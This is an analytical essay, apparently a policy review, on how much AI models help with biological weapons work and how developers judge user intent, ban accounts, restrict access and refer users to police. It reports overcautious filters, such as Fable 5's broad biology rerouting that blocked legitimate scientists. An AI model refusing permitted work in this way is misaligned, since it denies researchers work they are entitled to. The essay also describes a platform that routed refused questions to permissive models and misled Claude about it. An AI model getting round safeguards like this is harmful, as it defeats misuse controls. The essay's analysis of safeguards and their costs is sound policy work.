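Active Site's participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since. One measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Epoch AI considers it more informative than two other common biology tests, partly because it tests tacit knowledge. Experts average 22 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues' novices reached 28 per cent with the models of mid-2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on its own, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model.

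For the same system card, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Since participants made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, a difference of about one error may be due to chance.

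Anthropic has since used harmless problems as stand-ins for weapons work. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still noticed small technical problems that the model had missed. If the result holds for weapons, it matters most for CSIS's trained scientist, who has the laboratory skills but lacks a speciality.

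Mythos 5.2, a later version, seems to save more time. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the work participants did with it in two scenarios would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These time savings are graders' estimates, with no comparison to people working without the model. Most participants also said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but Active Site's results are a reason to distrust such impressions. Over the eight weeks, its internet-only participants grew more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models grew less convinced that the models were helping.

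### Whether hands-on skill is still the barrier

Some researchers think that tacit knowledge was never as important as safety assessments assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They argue that a model can put the main elements of success in such projects into words. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained guidance they judged accurate for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. These conversations don't show whether a novice could carry out the guidance.

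Active Site's results give only mixed support to the view that hands-on skill remains the barrier. Participants with models that did well on biology tests still rarely finished the work. But growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling, went much better than the researchers expected, even for people without models. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the models gave wrong information, which developers can correct without improving anyone's hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. On this reading, Active Site's results reflect both poor hands-on skill and poor advice, and newer models may have reduced only the poor advice.

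Automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, models can now write the code for liquid-handling robots, though few laboratories have such robots. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI designs the experiments and people carry them out. It also predicts that AI agents will let experts test far more designs, a benefit that a trial of novices would miss.

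Repeating Active Site's trial with newer models would show whether they help more, but not whether a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. To test this, the organisers could add a group with an experienced in-person coach and no model. If coached novices did far better than the other groups, lack of skill would be the likely barrier, and the gap between the coached group and the model group would show how much of that skill a model fails to supply. If coaching hardly helped, the obstacle would more likely be time or the difficulty of the tasks. The trial should also include trained biologists, with and without models, because they may be closer to being able to complete the work. All participants could work with harmless organisms, as in Active Site's trial.

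The trial would have to be bigger as well. If 5 per cent of people succeed with only the internet, the organisers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 430 in each group to detect a rise to 10 per cent. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, would provide more information from fewer people.

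### What forecasters make of the evidence

Before Active Site's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30 and 40 per cent.

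The institute also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 65 of the original forecasters answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 of them did not change their answer. When the institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial, their median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of participants succeeded and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. A tenfold rise in success would raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if the forecasters see laboratory skill as one of several steps needed to cause such an outbreak.

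In the institute's earlier survey, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year when they assumed more capable models. One of the assumed abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but later testing suggested that o3 could do it by April 2025.

The median estimate from the experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* fell back to about 0.4 per cent when they assumed that screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory and that capable models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaks. On those figures, the two measures together would remove more than 90 per cent of the risk that the more capable models added. If a model with the same abilities were open-weight, only the DNA screening would remain in place.

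## What counts as evidence of intent

Forecasts of outbreaks concern whole populations, but developers also have to judge individual accounts. When someone asks a model for help with a dangerous virus, the developer must decide whether to answer, refuse, ban the account or call the police. Its staff have to infer the user's intent from what they type, how they connect to the service and sometimes what they have bought or done.

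### Ranking the signs

A sign is good evidence of intent if people who plan harm show it much more often than people who don't. An alarming sign may be nearly worthless by this standard if plenty of harmless people show it too. The usual signs rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

| Sign | Innocent explanation that competes with it |
|---|---|
| Acts, such as testing a weapon | Lawful defence work, or research that uses the same methods |
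| Acquisition of materials | Ordinary research, business or a hobby |
| A stated aim to cause harm | A joke, fiction, anger or private thoughts |
| Persistence after a refusal | The safeguard blocked legitimate work by mistake |
| Concealment | Regional blocks, trade secrets or a wish for privacy |
| Affiliation, for instance with a military institute | Armies also pay for vaccines and treatments |
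| Content of requests | Study, medicine or defence against the same threat |

Particular facts can change this order. A threat that names a victim and a date is better evidence of intent than the purchase of a common laboratory chemical. A few requests are so specific to an attack that they have almost no innocent explanation.

Actions are the strongest evidence of intent because they take effort and people rarely do them as a joke. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Actions in biology are rarely this clear, because a laboratory that infects animals with a modified virus may be working on a weapon or a vaccine.

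Purchases usually show intent only when combined with other evidence. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotations. Each request looked mundane, but in briefings to a director, the manager described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

A stated harmful aim is much stronger evidence than a stated harmless one, since anyone can claim to be doing research. Persistence after a refusal is weaker evidence when the safeguard often blocks harmless requests. If a filter blocks many ordinary biology questions, most people who rephrase a blocked question will be biologists trying to do their work.

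How suspicious concealment is depends on what the user hides and from whom. Many people hide their location or identity online, but hiding the purpose of the work from the model is more suspicious. The Yemeni group did this by splitting its work across many sessions so that none revealed the whole project. Affiliation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

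### The five biology cases

The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases showed several of these signs, but none stated an aim to cause harm. Anthropic withheld their names, countries and institutions. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

In May 2026 one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and evade the immune system. Vaccine developers can learn from such work, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute.

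Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. The platform used a service that kept no record of conversations. The platform's developer also arranged for more permissive models to receive the questions Claude would refuse, and described this to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. That description may have been a cover story, or the developer may have honestly thought that the refusals paying customers complained about were excessive. Either way, the developer's evasions are weak evidence of what any one scientist on the platform wanted.

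In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain emerging in nature, or help someone create one. The researcher connected through American servers and used a privacy-focused email provider, but worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting. The group probably had samples of the virus, as one would expect of any laboratory that studies it. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company thought had provided mainly clerical help.

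Another grant application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant drafted it in about an hour with Claude Opus 5, through a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The filters allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account's random email address and anonymised connection belonged to the reseller, so they reveal little about the applicant, who may simply have bought access from whoever was selling it.

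The remaining cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, explicitly to find painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. The researcher had cited papers on the dual-use nature of protein design, which shows awareness of the danger, but conscientious scientists cite such papers too.

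The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. This is perhaps the most suspicious detail in the five cases. But scientists also write vaguely to protect unpublished results or to follow a funder's secrecy rules. The researcher was presumably withholding the identities from the reports' readers rather than from Claude, since Claude had seen enough for Anthropic to identify the toxins.

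Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers because they had evaded its regional limits. But anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they work on toxins or malaria, so doing it doesn't distinguish malicious users from the rest. It shows that the two researchers broke Anthropic's rules, and perhaps that they badly wanted to use the model, but it isn't evidence that they were working on weapons.

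Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, drew a stronger conclusion than Anthropic did. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Weber knows a great deal about state weapons programmes and may be right, but the published details do not establish that he is. David Stiefel is more cautious in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, urging readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact.

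Nobody outside Anthropic can check the cases. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The critic has a point, because without the institution, the country or the full conversations, a reader cannot tell whether another expert would have found the work suspicious. Anthropic also has a sound reason for secrecy, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. It could answer much of the objection by showing the complete files to independent biologists under a confidentiality agreement and publishing how often they agreed with its staff.

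### Open malice and hidden programmes

Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because a capable one would know that AI companies look for dangerous uses and would present the work as ordinary science. It cites as a precedent Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992, said that some scientists learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

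The Biopreparat precedent supports a somewhat different conclusion from the one Anthropic draws. In a state programme, evidence about the user can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the work. Most Biopreparat scientists had no harmful intent to hide, so if they had used a chatbot, their stated aims would have been sincere. Their superiors wanted the weapons, but might never have opened an account.

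Anthropic's own weapons cases only partly match the claim about open malice. The Yemeni group hid what its software was for, which fits the claim, but the Moscow procurement manager wrote openly about avoiding trade controls. A Chinese user whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions built software for suppressing air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. These people had considerable expertise and took some precautions, but still revealed a good deal. Perhaps they thought nobody was reading, or found the model more useful when they told it what they wanted.

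Such examples can't show how common carelessness is among capable actors, because the report doesn't include those who successfully hid their purpose. Even if most openly malicious users are amateurs, that doesn't mean a user with a plausible scientific purpose is a skilled attacker in disguise. Nearly all such users are scientists or students. An investigator who treats a lack of suspicious statements as a sign of cunning will find evidence against every user, whether or not the user says anything suspicious.

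Amateurs can also be dangerous. A person with no training who announces a plan to shoot people may be able to carry it out, and companies have a better chance of stopping that person than of uncovering a secret state bioweapons program like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose that a service has 10 million users and 10 of them intend serious harm. A filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 of the others. That sounds like an excellent filter, but one in 1,000 of nearly 10 million people is about 10,000, so

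chance that a flagged user is malicious = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

More than 99.9 per cent of the flagged users are innocent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When a trait is very rare, even a small error rate in testing for it produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Investigators can then look for a further sign, such as an attempt to hide the purpose of the work. Suppose that this sign is 50 times as common among malicious users as among innocent ones, and that it is independent of whatever triggered the filter. The new evidence multiplies the odds:

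new odds = (9 / 10,000) × 50 = 0.045

If half of malicious users and 1 per cent of innocent ones show the sign, about 105 of the 10,009 flagged users will show it. Only four or five of those 105 will be malicious, which is about 4 per cent, or odds of 0.045 to 1. An investigator who pursued only those 105 people would miss more than half of the 10 who intend harm.

Another independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 69 per cent, but independent signs are hard to find. Someone who buys access from a reseller will often also have an anonymous connection, a random email address and a false location. An analyst who multiplies the odds for each of these signs is counting one fact several times, and can become almost certain of a user's guilt because of a single purchase.

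The same filter does much better against a common crime. If 10,000 of the 10 million users intended fraud, it would catch 9,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so nearly half of the flagged users would have that intent. Developers can therefore rely on evidence of intent much more for fraud than for biological weapons.

A low probability may still justify a mild response, such as having someone read the conversation. Reading 10,009 conversations for ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks, which is manageable for a large company. Reviewers can start with the most worrying ones by using a score like the one Anthropic uses to rank accounts. Banning all 10,009 users would be much harder to justify, and sending the police to all of them would be clearly unreasonable.

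### What developers do when they cannot tell

If reviewers still don't know what a user wants, the developer can look for another reason to act. Anthropic did this with the toxin researchers. It had to show only that they had broken its regional rules, which is much easier to prove than a plan to make weapons. But this works only against people who break some other rule, and it treats a malaria researcher in the same country just as harshly. Bans also may not last, since the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days under new identities.

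A developer can also restrict a capability for everyone, whatever their intent. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 came with a very broad biology filter that passed questions to a less capable model. AI researchers quickly objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a narrower filter would have taken more research and delayed the release by weeks or months.

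The company rewrote the filter's rules in August with advice from outside experts. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, reports that this cut biology-related rerouting by roughly 85 per cent. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* points out that Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so scientists could not use it for professional research or drug development.

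OpenAI took a similar approach to violence in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. The first rule makes ChatGPT less helpful to historians of terrorism, but it also prevents attackers from getting more detail by posing as historians.

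The remaining option is to give verified users capabilities that others cannot have. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes for people in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that by August 2026 the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government.

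OpenAI has several programmes of this kind. Organisations that apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must describe themselves and what they want to do, and can then use OpenAI's mainstream models for legitimate biology. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life-science research, to eligible institutions. Under *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it also pays for trusted developers to use that model to build defences against biological threats.

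Verification helps partly because it makes the group with access smaller. If one user in a million intends serious harm, a group of 20,000 verified scientists would contain 0.02 such people on average, even if the vetting detected nobody. If scientists were ten times as likely as other users to intend it, the figure would be 0.2. Verified users also know that the developer can identify them, which may deter some of those who do intend harm.

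A developer can verify an applicant's institution much more easily than the applicant's purpose. Scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's covert bioweapons organisation, had real laboratories, qualifications and publications. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before prosecutors could charge him. Trusted access is therefore a better defence against novices and impostors than against insiders or state programmes, and developers still need to monitor the people they admit.

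These arrangements slow legitimate researchers down and deny them some help. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* states that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some of them, but the programme is open only to selected institutions with service agreements. A large drug company can sign such an agreement and employ someone to handle the application. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may be unable to get access. So may a public-health institute in a country that the developer does not serve, even if it is the first to see a new outbreak.

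Anthropic nevertheless regards trusted access as the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It argues that a filter cannot identify intent in technical dual-use work, so it cannot prevent the harm without also blocking some of the benefit. The toxin cases support this, because the filter let most of that work through as designed. The argument is weaker for routine biology, where the August changes show that a developer can remove many false alarms without checking users' identities.

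### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

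OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. They decided against it because the company's rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

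In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer a user to police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect. The date matters because if OpenAI changed the criteria before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reports that the government later asked for a review of past cases.

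The published threshold changed little. In 2025, Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that OpenAI "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The main change was in how much evidence reviewers need to conclude that a risk is imminent.

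British Columbia's government, which sued OpenAI in September, says one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is uncertain, because the police might have visited and found no grounds to act. But the police had information that OpenAI lacked. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* notes that the suspect had a history of mental health contacts with the police. A sign that looks weak to a company can look stronger to someone who already has a file on the person.

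More evidence may have appeared before the attack. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes a Mother Jones account of conversations in the preceding months, in which she discussed an ammunition device she had made. The device alone might suggest a shooting hobby, but it would have been much better evidence of intent in someone previously banned for violent content. On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of her conversations with limited redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release may let outsiders judge how much OpenAI's reviewers could have known in June 2025.

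A company does not need to think an attack likely before it calls the police. A referral is worthwhile if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the user will attack, s is the chance that the police would prevent it, H is the harm an attack would do and C is the harm of sending the police to an innocent person. Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken visit and the police would prevent one attack in five. A referral is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.5 per cent, although at that level 199 of every 200 people referred would be innocent. These figures are invented, and s would probably fall if companies sent the police more cases than they could investigate.

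Mistaken referrals can do serious harm, especially if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, and someone planning an attack can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer. Many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report users.

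Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude one Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, and then that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her after Anthropic reported the messages, and she faced a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

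Either explanation could be true, and Anthropic could not have verified either one from the conversation. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what it may do but not the threshold it applies, how quickly it acts or what happens to cases that fall below it. He does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. Speed matters as well as accuracy, and more than three and a half days passed between the man's threat and the call to the police.

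OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, it gave no baseline for comparison, so the figure does not show whether the company is reporting too many people or too few. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To assess the referral threshold, readers would need to know how many referrals led police to a weapon or a plan, how many led them to innocent people, and how many users OpenAI banned but did not report went on to hurt someone.
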